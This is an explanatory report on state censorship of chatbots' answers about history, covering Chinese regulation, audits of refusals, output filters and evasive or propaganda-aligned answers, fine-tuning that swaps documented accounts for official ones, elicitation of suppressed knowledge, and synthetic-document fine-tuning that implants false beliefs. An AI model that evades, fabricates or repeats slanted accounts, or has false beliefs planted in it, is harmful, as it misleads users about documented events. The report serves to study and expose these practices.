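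The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether readers resist an account that goes against their politics. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, moving them by 0.17 points. The default version did not differ significantly from Wikipedia in any of the three groups. Small effects are harder to detect in these smaller groups, but further analysis gave moderate support for there being no difference.

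Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, called the effects "modest" but said they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). The experiment could not test that, because people read each summary once and answered straight away. It also did not test accounts slanted by a human writer. A slanted magazine article might have moved opinions just as much, so the results show that framing matters but not that chatbots are unusually persuasive. The researchers did not test false accounts either, which might have a larger effect or might make readers suspicious.

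Readers also seem to remember AI summaries well. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on recall. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary of about 500 words or a text adapted from a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. The second covered both events and used Wikipedia as the human-written text. In each experiment, readers of the AI version answered more factual questions correctly, by 0.48 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the AI version did better than about 68% of those who read the human one.

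Telling people that a machine had written the summary did not reduce the benefit, and neither did a political slant. Readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher than readers of the other AI versions. The researchers suspect that the AI texts helped because they were easier to read, since they had shorter sentences and scored better on standard readability formulas.

The first recall experiment favored the AI summary, because the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers so that its summary would contain the relevant facts. In the second experiment they removed this advantage by choosing questions whose answers appeared in every version, and the effect was the same size. The second experiment also used the same events, four versions and final sample size (1,912) as the opinion study, so the two papers probably report on the same people and are not independent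 evidence about how people respond to AI summaries.

Better recall is useful when the summary is accurate, but if it comes from clear prose, people would probably also remember an altered account better when a chatbot wrote it. Readers of the slanted versions learned the facts just as well, and their opinions moved in the direction of the slant, which gives this some support.

### Whether people look for what is withheld

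Readers could make up for an altered answer by looking for other accounts. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied how often people do this when it costs them almost nothing. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. China's system for blocking foreign websites, the Great Firewall, kept them from reading most major Western news sites without special software. The researchers set aside the 331 students who already had such software and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast service that normally cost $25 a month.

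Among students who received only the subscription, 55% activated it. In the same period, 86% of those who won a free account with a video-streaming site activated theirs, so the low figure was not because students ignored the emails. The students who used the software spent their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost none on blocked news sites. Fewer than 5% of the active users read foreign news regularly.

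Some of the students also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they got newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media, which made hardly any difference. Over the next two months, the researchers ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students started reading the site and continued after the payments stopped. Those given both the subscription and the encouragement read it for an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than those given the subscription alone. That increase is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that paying subscribers in the United States averaged. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

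The encouraged students also learned about the past. They spent more time on Wikipedia, and by the end they were 42.4% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Virtually nobody claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest that the researchers had invented, so the students weren't simply claiming to know every protest on the list. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly, but Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small to inform the student body as a whole.

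Chen and Yang think an important reason for the students' reluctance to use uncensored sources was that they underestimated how much they would learn, though habit may also have played a part. Nearly all the students knew from the start that China censors the internet, and fear doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because a payment of $2.50 was enough to overcome their reluctance. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Yang said people need to be told where to look.

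The experiment is limited evidence about chatbots. It ended in 2017, mainly concerned current news, and studied students at elite universities, who may be more curious than other people or have more to gain from the present system. About a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. Still, if these students rarely looked for censored news when they had free access to it, most chatbot users seem unlikely to look for a second account of an event when the first one reads well.

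People are more likely to look for information when they can see that someone is hiding it. Some of the students noticed that the Great Firewall had blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, and they then spent significantly more time reading it. A fluent chatbot answer that has been altered doesn't show readers that anything is hidden, so it doesn't prompt them to look further.

Chatbots could also expose people to censored history that they wouldn't seek out. Chen and Yang found that most students in their study saw no reason to visit a foreign news site. A student who asks an uncensored chatbot about Beijing's architecture might learn about June 1989 without looking for it. This depends on which chatbot people use, and in China the state influences that choice.

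### What a single composed answer changes

People relied on intermediaries to learn about the past long before chatbots. Most never visited an archive, and instead read a school textbook, looked things up in an encyclopedia, or clicked on one of the first results in a search engine. States tried to control all three.

The objection is largely right about textbooks. Like a chatbot, a textbook gives a single account, usually without showing how historians reached it, and pupils have to learn it for the exam. In a country with one approved history textbook, a chatbot that repeats the official account changes little for pupils, though it may bring that account to adults and extend it to subjects the textbook never covered.

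A chatbot's answer can show the reader less about its sources than a search engine does. Someone who searches for June 1989 on an uncensored search engine gets a list of pages with the publishers' names, perhaps a newspaper, a human rights group and a Chinese embassy. The ranking influences which pages the reader opens, but the reader can see that several accounts exist and who published each one. A chatbot chooses among the sources and merges them into one answer, so the reader learns that they disagreed only if the answer mentions it. Someone who wants to hide an account from search users has to push down or block every page that contains it, whereas whoever controls a chatbot has to change only its answer.

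Website traffic data support this distinction. Services that list links have tended to help the sites they link to. When Google News shut down in Spain, for example, visits to Spanish news sites fell. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan argue that AI Overviews have the opposite effect because some readers get what they need before reaching the source. Wikipedia lost visits even though it is among the sites that AI summaries cite most. The change has been gradual. As Open Future points out, Google began showing panels of Wikipedia content in its search results in 2012. But those panels mostly repeated text that anyone could find on Wikipedia, along with a public record of who had edited it and when, which a chatbot's answer lacks.

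Unlike a pupil reading a textbook, a chatbot user who doubts an answer can ask for the evidence, the opposing view, or the names of historians who disagree. The replies come from the same model under the same hidden instructions, so asking helps most when the operator has no reason to hide the answer.

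## Refusals and blocked answers

The argument's second premise is that a state can change what chatbots tell people about the past, and the bluntest way to do this is to prevent an answer. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders describes asking three leading Chinese chatbots in 2025 about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. None gave any information about him. A user often can't tell from the reply alone whether the model declined, a filter blocked the answer, or the model had learned too little to give one.

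### Telling refusals, blocks, evasion and ignorance apart

| Cause | What the user sees | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | An apology or a statement that it cannot discuss the subject | It persists when someone runs the downloaded model without the operator's filters |
| Block by an outside filter | An error, a stock phrase, or an answer that vanishes | The server sends an error code or a filter signal, or the model had already begun to answer |
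| Evasion | A fluent reply that avoids the question | The same model answers a matching question about another country directly |
| Ignorance | An admission, a mistake or an invention | The model does equally badly on obscure subjects that no government cares about |

In one test, the press freedom group asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates. The chatbot named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as soon as "Liu" appeared. This is a clear case of blocking, because the model was already writing the name and so neither lacked the information nor refused to give it.

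The wording of a refusal is a less reliable clue to whether a filter or the model produced it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues attribute a message to a filter if it appears word for word in reply to different questions, and attribute more varied refusals to the model's training. But in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues received the same English apology from DeepSeek 36 times with no filter signal in the data from the server, and concluded that the model had produced it.

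Fortune (2025) ran a small DeepSeek model on a laptop, without the operator's filters, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre. This result is weak evidence about R1, the large model that DeepSeek offered online, because the small one was another company's model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites a study, R1dacted, that traced censorship in R1 to the weights as well as the online service, so removing the filters would restore only some of the answers.

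Evasion is hard to distinguish from a misunderstanding. In late 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the government's Covid restrictions. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek was asked about these "white paper" protests, it replied about policy documents called white papers. The reply may have been an honest mistake, but it also praised Chinese people's freedom of speech, which has nothing to do with policy documents. Asking again in more specific terms would be a better test than judging a single reply.

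### China's rules for chatbots

On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there.

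Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with "fake and harmful information". The article does not name any historical event, so companies have to work out for themselves which true statements are unacceptable. An accurate account of June 1989, for example, could violate the article by harming the nation's image, even though the same article requires companies to make their answers more accurate.

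Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a description that fits almost any popular chatbot. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. A national standard in force since November 2025, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out what a provider should do:

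1. Sample each source of training text before collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Sample the text again after collecting it.
2. Filter all the training data, for example with keywords, classification software or manual checks.
3. Treat the safety of the model's answers as a main goal of training. The standard suggests keeping a bank of risky test questions, training the model on them, and testing again after each update.
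4. Make sure that at least 90% of sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks.
5. Refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.

The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, which lists it as recommended, not mandatory. The translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard. But Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so they know what the authorities expect.

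Under the fifth rule, a company cannot comply by refusing all political questions, so it has a reason to train its model to give an acceptable account instead. This takes more work than adding a filter.

The obligations continue after release. Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and a company that has committed a crime can be prosecuted.

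By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the national filing, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports that the regulator listed 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services filed in 2025, more than half of that total.

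The regulator also checks how companies apply the rules. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), quote a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI. It said that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies, including 360, improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content.

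### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, seven from 2023 and two from 2025. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the authorities had blocked individually. Most questions began "Please tell me about" and named a person, event or law. The researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations, though they managed fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

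The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They also counted the rare cases with no reply as refusals, so their figures may include some blocked answers. The method agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Origin | Refusals in Chinese | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% | 8% |
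| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, two versions (2023) | US | 1% and 3% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | US | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | US | 0% | 6–7% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | US | 0% | 8% |

(The figures are rounded, and some models ran at more than one setting.)

Chinese and American models differ greatly in how often they refuse, but less consistently in accuracy. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate about as often as the American models. However, BaiChuan answered only 40% of the time, so if its 8% rate of completely inaccurate replies is a share of all replies, including refusals, about one in five of its actual answers was completely wrong. Chinese models also gave shorter replies on average, even excluding refusals.

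Pan and Xu found three forms of complete inaccuracy:

- Refutation: the answer disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China described him as one.
- Avoidance: the answer omits the main point. Asked about internet censorship, a model said that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the Great Firewall.
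- Fabrication: the answer is invented. A model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

The first two match what an official spokesman might say. The third does not, since no Chinese official would have reason to present Liu as a Japanese scientist. It looks more like the model made something up because its training text lacked information about him. Censorship may be why that information was missing, but the model could have produced this answer without anyone scripting it.

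BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, including Tiananmen, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. Pan and Xu report minimal refusals on seven questions about what they call tragic historical events, including the famine of 1959–61, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. The other Chinese models followed a similar pattern. Seven questions is a small sample, and a model that answers may still give a softened account, but the models did not refuse to discuss everything that embarrasses the Party. The Party has an official account of the Cultural Revolution that a model can repeat, whereas the Party prefers silence about June 1989.

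### Whether the rules caused the refusals

Chinese companies might have built models that refuse more for reasons unrelated to the rules. Pan and Xu tested several.

Chinese models may learn from more Chinese text, which censors have been thinning out for decades, and this could explain why they refuse more often than foreign models. If that were the whole explanation, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. However, some of the English questions were blunter. They asked about the "Great Chinese Famine" and the Tiananmen "massacre", while the Chinese versions used the milder names "three years of difficulty" and "June Fourth incident". This could have produced extra refusals in English and made the effect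 of language look smaller than it is.

If Chinese companies have different customers, less money or weaker technology, that should affect their models' answers on every subject. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Mao Zedong, the 1911 Revolution and a law against domestic violence. On these, the Chinese models refused far less often and came much closer to the foreign ones. This is good evidence against general weakness as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against gaps in the training text, because Pan and Xu confirmed that the subjects were less sensitive by searching Baidu, a censored search engine. Subjects that are easy to find on Baidu are probably also well covered in Chinese training text.

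The third comparison is between models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect. The ChatGLM version tested was released before and refused 10% of the time, while the three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. Among foreign models, refusal rates hardly differed between those released before and after that date. But the comparison includes only one early Chinese model, and ChatGLM was developed at a university, which may also explain its low refusal rate.

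Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. They compared models from different companies and did not observe any company changing a model in response to a rule. The regulator's own account of its 2025 campaign provides some of this missing evidence, since it describes companies strengthening their political filters under official pressure. State pressure almost certainly caused some of the refusals, but nobody knows what share.

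### Where five services block answers

Ablove and colleagues studied the filters around the models. In March 2025 they asked five Chinese services 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, asking each question five times in each language. A program typed the questions into a browser as a person would. The researchers also decrypted the data passing between the browser and the server, so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

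All five services filtered both questions and answers. Baidu's service could also stop a question just before its web search, and three services sometimes stopped after searching but before answering.

| Service (company) | Versions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 (78%) | Output, 79% of its blocks |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 (49%) | Output, 53% |
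| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 (37%) | Output, 62% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 (26%) | Input, 74% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 (6%) | Input, 89% |

All five companies operate under the same national rules, yet Baidu's service blocked 13 times as many versions as ByteDance's. The state evidently leaves much of the detail to the companies. (A low figure does not mean that a service is open, because its model may refuse or evade without help from a filter.)

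In four services, any question that triggered the input filter in one run triggered it in all five. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese, as well as a question about "May 35th", code for 4 June.

The output filters were inconsistent. In 349 cases, a filter blocked an answer at least once in five runs, but it blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. Because the wording of an answer varies, a forbidden name may appear in one run and not in the next. In one test, Qwen's server sent the browser a correct answer to "Who is the leader of China?", but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the withheld answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so these models could produce the information.

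The models' own refusals were also inconsistent, occurring in about three runs out of five, so a user who asked again might well have received an answer. One question DeepSeek refused was "What happened during the great leap forward?", a subject on which Pan and Xu found few refusals.

Shorter tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan produced the same pattern of input blocks, so the filters also affect users abroad. Companies update these services often, so the exact figures for 2025 have probably changed.

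### Audits of newer models

Newer Chinese models still refuse political requests about China more often than the same requests about other places. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. Each had a Chinese, a foreign and a fictional version that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. When asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the Chinese versions, 24% of the foreign ones and 29% of the fictional ones. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but not with the same petition in China.

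These requests concern political activity today, not history, but they rule out two other explanations for the refusals. A model that was simply cautious would have refused the foreign versions just as often. The models also understood what they were refusing. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests, three of the four recognised 95% of the criticism as harmless expression that did not organise anyone, although Chinese models refused many such requests.

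The same study shows that counting only refusals misses evasive replies, which made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English. These replies included heavily qualified advice and suggestions to use official channels. An audit that searches for the word "sorry" would count many of them as normal answers.

American models refused 23% of the Chinese versions and none of the foreign ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board found American models sometimes apply authoritarian countries' restrictions to users elsewhere.

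*InfoOps Bench* (2026) includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims but only 18% of those based on the critical ones. Moonshot AI's servers blocked 55 of 200 such requests before its Kimi K3 model could answer. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied more often with the critical claims than with the harmless ones.

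Filters also catch questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, a 2026 benchmark of financial questions, found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Eight models from Chinese providers refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts. Another Chinese model never refused, but the testers had reached it through an intermediary, so the company's own service might still have had a filter.

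Some audits count refusals together with false answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, and that refusals explain part of the difference. A refusal leaves the user without a correction, but repeating the claim does more harm. Because the 53% includes both, it is a poor measure of how often Chinese chatbots spread falsehoods.

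### Russian models

Noels and colleagues at Ghent University compared 14 models from the West, China and Russia. They asked each one to tell them about 2,371 political figures in the official UN languages it supported, which produced 156,486 usable replies. Only 3.3% were refusals. Two Russian models, Yandex's YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, refused very often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia.

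Many of the Russian refusals were stock messages, which suggests filters outside the model. When the researchers asked YandexGPT in Russian about Hunter Biden, son of the former US president, it returned only a note that there were many sites on the subject and a link to Yandex's search engine. A link is more helpful than an apology, but it leaves the user dependent on the search results, which the state can also influence.

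The high refusal rate in Russian suggests that the companies had the domestic audience in mind, but that does not explain why YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. The researchers say they usually could not establish intent. They also counted as refusals some replies in which a model said it did not know the person, which may have been true.

Models from outside Russia also refused questions about politicians from their own countries. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures, and Google's Gemini, with its normal safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's model refused few questions about Chinese figures but left out more of what other models mentioned. The finding about omissions is tentative because there were only nine Chinese figures, out of 57, for whom at least 80% of the models agreed on a detail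 that an answer should include.

Officials in Russia and its ally Belarus want chatbots that promote a particular view. The two countries have announced a joint system that Ynetnews' *Russia and Belarus unveil censored 'patriotic AI' to rival the West* calls a "patriotic chatbot". Sergey Glazyev, who heads the secretariat of their alliance, said it should protect young people from the "manipulations of foreign models". A chatbot that refuses to answer cannot do this, because young people can still ask a foreign one.

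### A refusal to write Holocaust denial

Germany and several other countries make it a crime to deny the Holocaust. Suppose a user in Germany asks a chatbot for an article claiming that the Nazis never built gas chambers, and the chatbot declines because of the law. As in the Chinese case, a state has restricted what a chatbot says about the past.

Noels and colleagues count the suppression of illegal or false content as censorship, so their definition includes a model's refusal to write Holocaust denial. But this refusal does not rewrite history, because the user can still ask the same model what happened at Auschwitz, what evidence survives, what deniers claim and why historians reject it. By contrast, a chatbot that refuses to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 withholds the documented account.

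Any government can say that it is only suppressing falsehoods, so the German law's purpose does not settle the matter by itself. China's Article 4 also bans "fake and harmful information". The difference is that anyone can check the evidence for the Holocaust in archives in many countries, while the Chinese authorities have never published a full death toll for the June 1989 crackdown and punish people for discussing it.

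The German refusal would be more troubling if a clumsy filter blocked every question containing the words "Holocaust denial", because a student writing an essay about deniers would learn less about the past. That mistake would be harmful, but it would not help the German state hide anything. A law against blaming a nation's own citizens for documented crimes would rewrite history, even if it led a chatbot to refuse in exactly the same words.

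### Refusals on the four measures

The state spends little because companies do most of the work. They build the keyword lists, test the models and risk the penalties, while the regulator writes rules, processes filings and carries out audits. Companies must keep testing new models and adding keywords after each new scandal. Companies and users also bear the consequences of mistakes. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

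Refusals could affect a very large number of people. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to an official report described by Cao (2026). Users abroad encounter many of the same filters. But a refusal affects only people who ask about the subject, and people who have never heard of the June 1989 Tiananmen crackdown are unlikely to ask about it.

Refusals are much easier to notice than articles missing from a database, because the message shows that something is wrong. An obvious refusal may also make people curious, as the blocking of *The Economist* did with some of Chen and Yang's students. Researchers can repeat the same questions every month and count the refusals, though evasion is harder to spot. But each refusal appears on only one person's screen, as Liu and colleagues point out, whereas other people can notice when a public post disappears.

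How easily a user can get around a refusal depends mostly on where they live. Outside China, somebody who gets no answer from DeepSeek can ask another chatbot within seconds. Inside China, the authorities began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Article 20 lets the regulator order technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. A user there may try another Chinese chatbot or repeat the question. Repeating it sometimes works against an output filter but rarely against an input filter. Refusals don't change the documents, and a reader who later finds the documented account has no false version to unlearn.

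## Fine-tuning and instructions that replace one account with another

A state that wants people to believe a particular account of history gains more from a chatbot that gives that account than from one that refuses to answer. A user who asks about June 1989 and gets an apology knows that something is missing, but one who gets two smooth paragraphs about a period of unrest and the growth that followed has no reason to think so. China's rules discourage blanket refusals, which also gives companies a reason to replace the documented account rather than refuse. A developer can make a model do this by fine-tuning it, and an operator can do so with a hidden instruction.

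### How chosen examples change an answer

The imaginary model that learned from a thousand passages about the army entering Beijing gives a probability of 0.9 to a continuation that describes shooting and 0.1 to one that describes the restoration of order. If its developer wants it to produce only the second, staff can write several hundred questions about the spring of 1989, in as many wordings as they can think of, and attach an approved reply to each.

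The training program shows the model a question and computes the same penalty as in pretraining, −log *p*, on the words of the approved reply. The penalty for "restored order" starts at about 2.30. The program adjusts the weights until the approved continuation has a probability of, say, 0.99 and the penalty is about 0.01. Probabilities must sum to one, so a continuation that mentions the shooting instead now has a probability of at most 0.01, although none of the examples denied that the shooting happened.

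Before this training, the model might answer "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" like this: "The army entered the city with tanks, fired on unarmed civilians and cleared Tiananmen Square by dawn. The government put the known dead at about 300, but witnesses and rights groups say there may have been thousands."

Afterwards the model might answer: "In the spring of 1989 Beijing went through a period of political turmoil. In early June the government took decisive measures and restored order, which preserved the stability that China's later growth required."

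(Both answers are invented.) A historian would dispute the second answer's claim about growth. The rest of that answer is hard to call false, but it leaves out the deaths.

Training of this kind changes what the model is likely to write in situations that resemble the examples. It doesn't delete everything the model learned about 1989. If the staff forgot to include "How many people died?" in the examples, the model might still answer that question with the old account. Early Chinese models were uneven in this way. Willison (2024), summarising Leonard Lin's tests of Alibaba's Qwen 2, described the model as very sensitive to differences in the prompt.

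### Qwen's answers about China

In early 2026 the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, asked Qwen3, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, "What is China's international reputation?" Qwen3 replied that the world increasingly saw China in a positive light, and it listed achievements in renewable energy, infrastructure abroad and poverty reduction. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey had found that views of China around the world were broadly negative, though improving.

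The researchers also got the model to list the rules it was supposedly applying, which were to keep the answer positive, concentrate on China's achievements and avoid anything critical. They repeated the test several times and got the same list. When they changed the country to the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the model wrote that it should be "neutral and objective". When they asked about China's reputation for human rights, the list also included a rule against referring directly to Western countries or their standards.

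This list is the model's answer to the researchers' prompt, not a leaked company document. The prompt assumed that such rules existed, and a language model can write a plausible set whether or not it follows them. But the prompt made the same assumption about Belgium, so the difference between countries is better evidence than the list itself. The China Media Project describes the method as still being tested.

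There is also some evidence that such replacement is deliberate. The China Media Project quotes a journalism professor at Fudan University who wrote in December 2024, in a journal under the Party's propaganda department, that China should think about how generative AI could provide an alternative to "Western-centrism". Qwen3's answer offered such an alternative, though one professor's article doesn't show that Alibaba was ordered to provide it.

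The findings on historical events are similar. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) described a test by Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models. One Qwen model denied that forced labour camps for Uyghurs existed and deflected questions about Tiananmen Square. Hirundo judged that nearly nine in ten of the model's answers on sensitive subjects contained censorship, political bias or propaganda-like framing.

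The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the results, the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Balance is an imperfect standard for answers about history, because an answer that gave equal weight to the killing of civilians and to a denial of it would be balanced in one sense but still misleading.

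Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, compared a wider range of current models for the evaluation company Vals AI, using hundreds of political questions in several languages. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Audits of Chinese models from 2023 had found refusal rates of up to 60%, so companies seem to have moved from models that refuse to answer towards models that give the official account, although the audits used different questions.

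Their control is far from complete. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Party's narratives. Ozerov's score also measures agreement with official positions and approval of the government, so it cannot show what share of answers about the past was altered.

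### Chinese positions in answers about other countries

Models can also give an altered account when the user didn't ask about China. In April 2026, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to press freedom and political opposition. Anthropic's language model Claude scored each answer from 0, for no unnecessary mention of China, to 3, for an answer that barely discussed the country asked about and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

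CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that when asked how Australia views the current international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then described China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. CEIAS found 551 answers with a score of 2 or 3, about 10% of the 5,760 English answers that did not concern Taiwan. The topic mattered, but whether a country was friendly or hostile to China made no difference.

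The language of the question mattered too. On the ten most sensitive topics, these were the shares of answers in which material about China displaced much or all of the reply:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's regulations. That is plausible, but as with the filters, results differed widely between companies under the same rules, from 8% to 41% in English.

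In a separate assessment of Taiwan, CEIAS judged that 81% of the 160 English answers showed significant censorship, including answers to harmless questions. Qwen began a reply about the island's cuisine by saying that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

The test found almost no sign that the models insert Chinese positions into other countries' histories. All four gave clear answers about those histories. The evidence is thin, however, because history was only one of 40 topics, and a general question about Estonian history may never touch on anything the Party cares about. The scores also measured only the intrusion of China, so a completely wrong account of Estonian history that left out China would have scored 0.

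CEIAS asked each question once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host the models. Those companies may use modified versions or add their own instructions. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter user would have seen, and do not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of a hidden instruction.

### Whether the original facts are still in the model

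CBS News described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". A model could give that impression because its developer filtered the subject out of the pretraining text, so that it never learned the facts, or because fine-tuning made it unlikely to state facts it had learned. The answers are harder to restore in the first case, because someone has to teach the model the facts from the beginning.

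Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied this in two Qwen3 models. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, such as Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept those on which one of the models was least accurate. They then listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers would include. For a question about the symbols people use to remember 4 June 1989, these included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks.

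The Qwen3 models often gave false answers, but sometimes gave a correct one when the researchers repeated a question. The correct answers contained details so specific that the models are unlikely to have guessed them.

Two further results support the view that the models had learned the facts. When the researchers asked them to judge their own answers, the models identified false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. After the researchers trained them to be honest about unrelated subjects, the models also answered more truthfully on the censored ones. That training supplied no information about Uyghurs or Tiananmen, so the information must already have been in the weights.

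This doesn't show that every suppressed fact survives. The researchers preferred questions that sometimes produced true answers over questions that a model always refused. An American language model, not historians, supplied their list of facts, and another checked it. None of their methods removed all the false answers. But for many of the best-known events, fine-tuning appears to have hidden what the models learned in pretraining.

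### Experiments that implant false facts

A developer can try to change what a model treats as true, not only how it answers certain questions. Wang, Griffin and colleagues tested one way of doing this in Anthropic's *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). They had a language model write many documents that took a chosen claim for granted, then trained a model on those documents as if they were more pretraining text. Afterwards, the model generally behaved as though the claim were true, even when it was false. This worked on models of different sizes for all but the most implausible claims.

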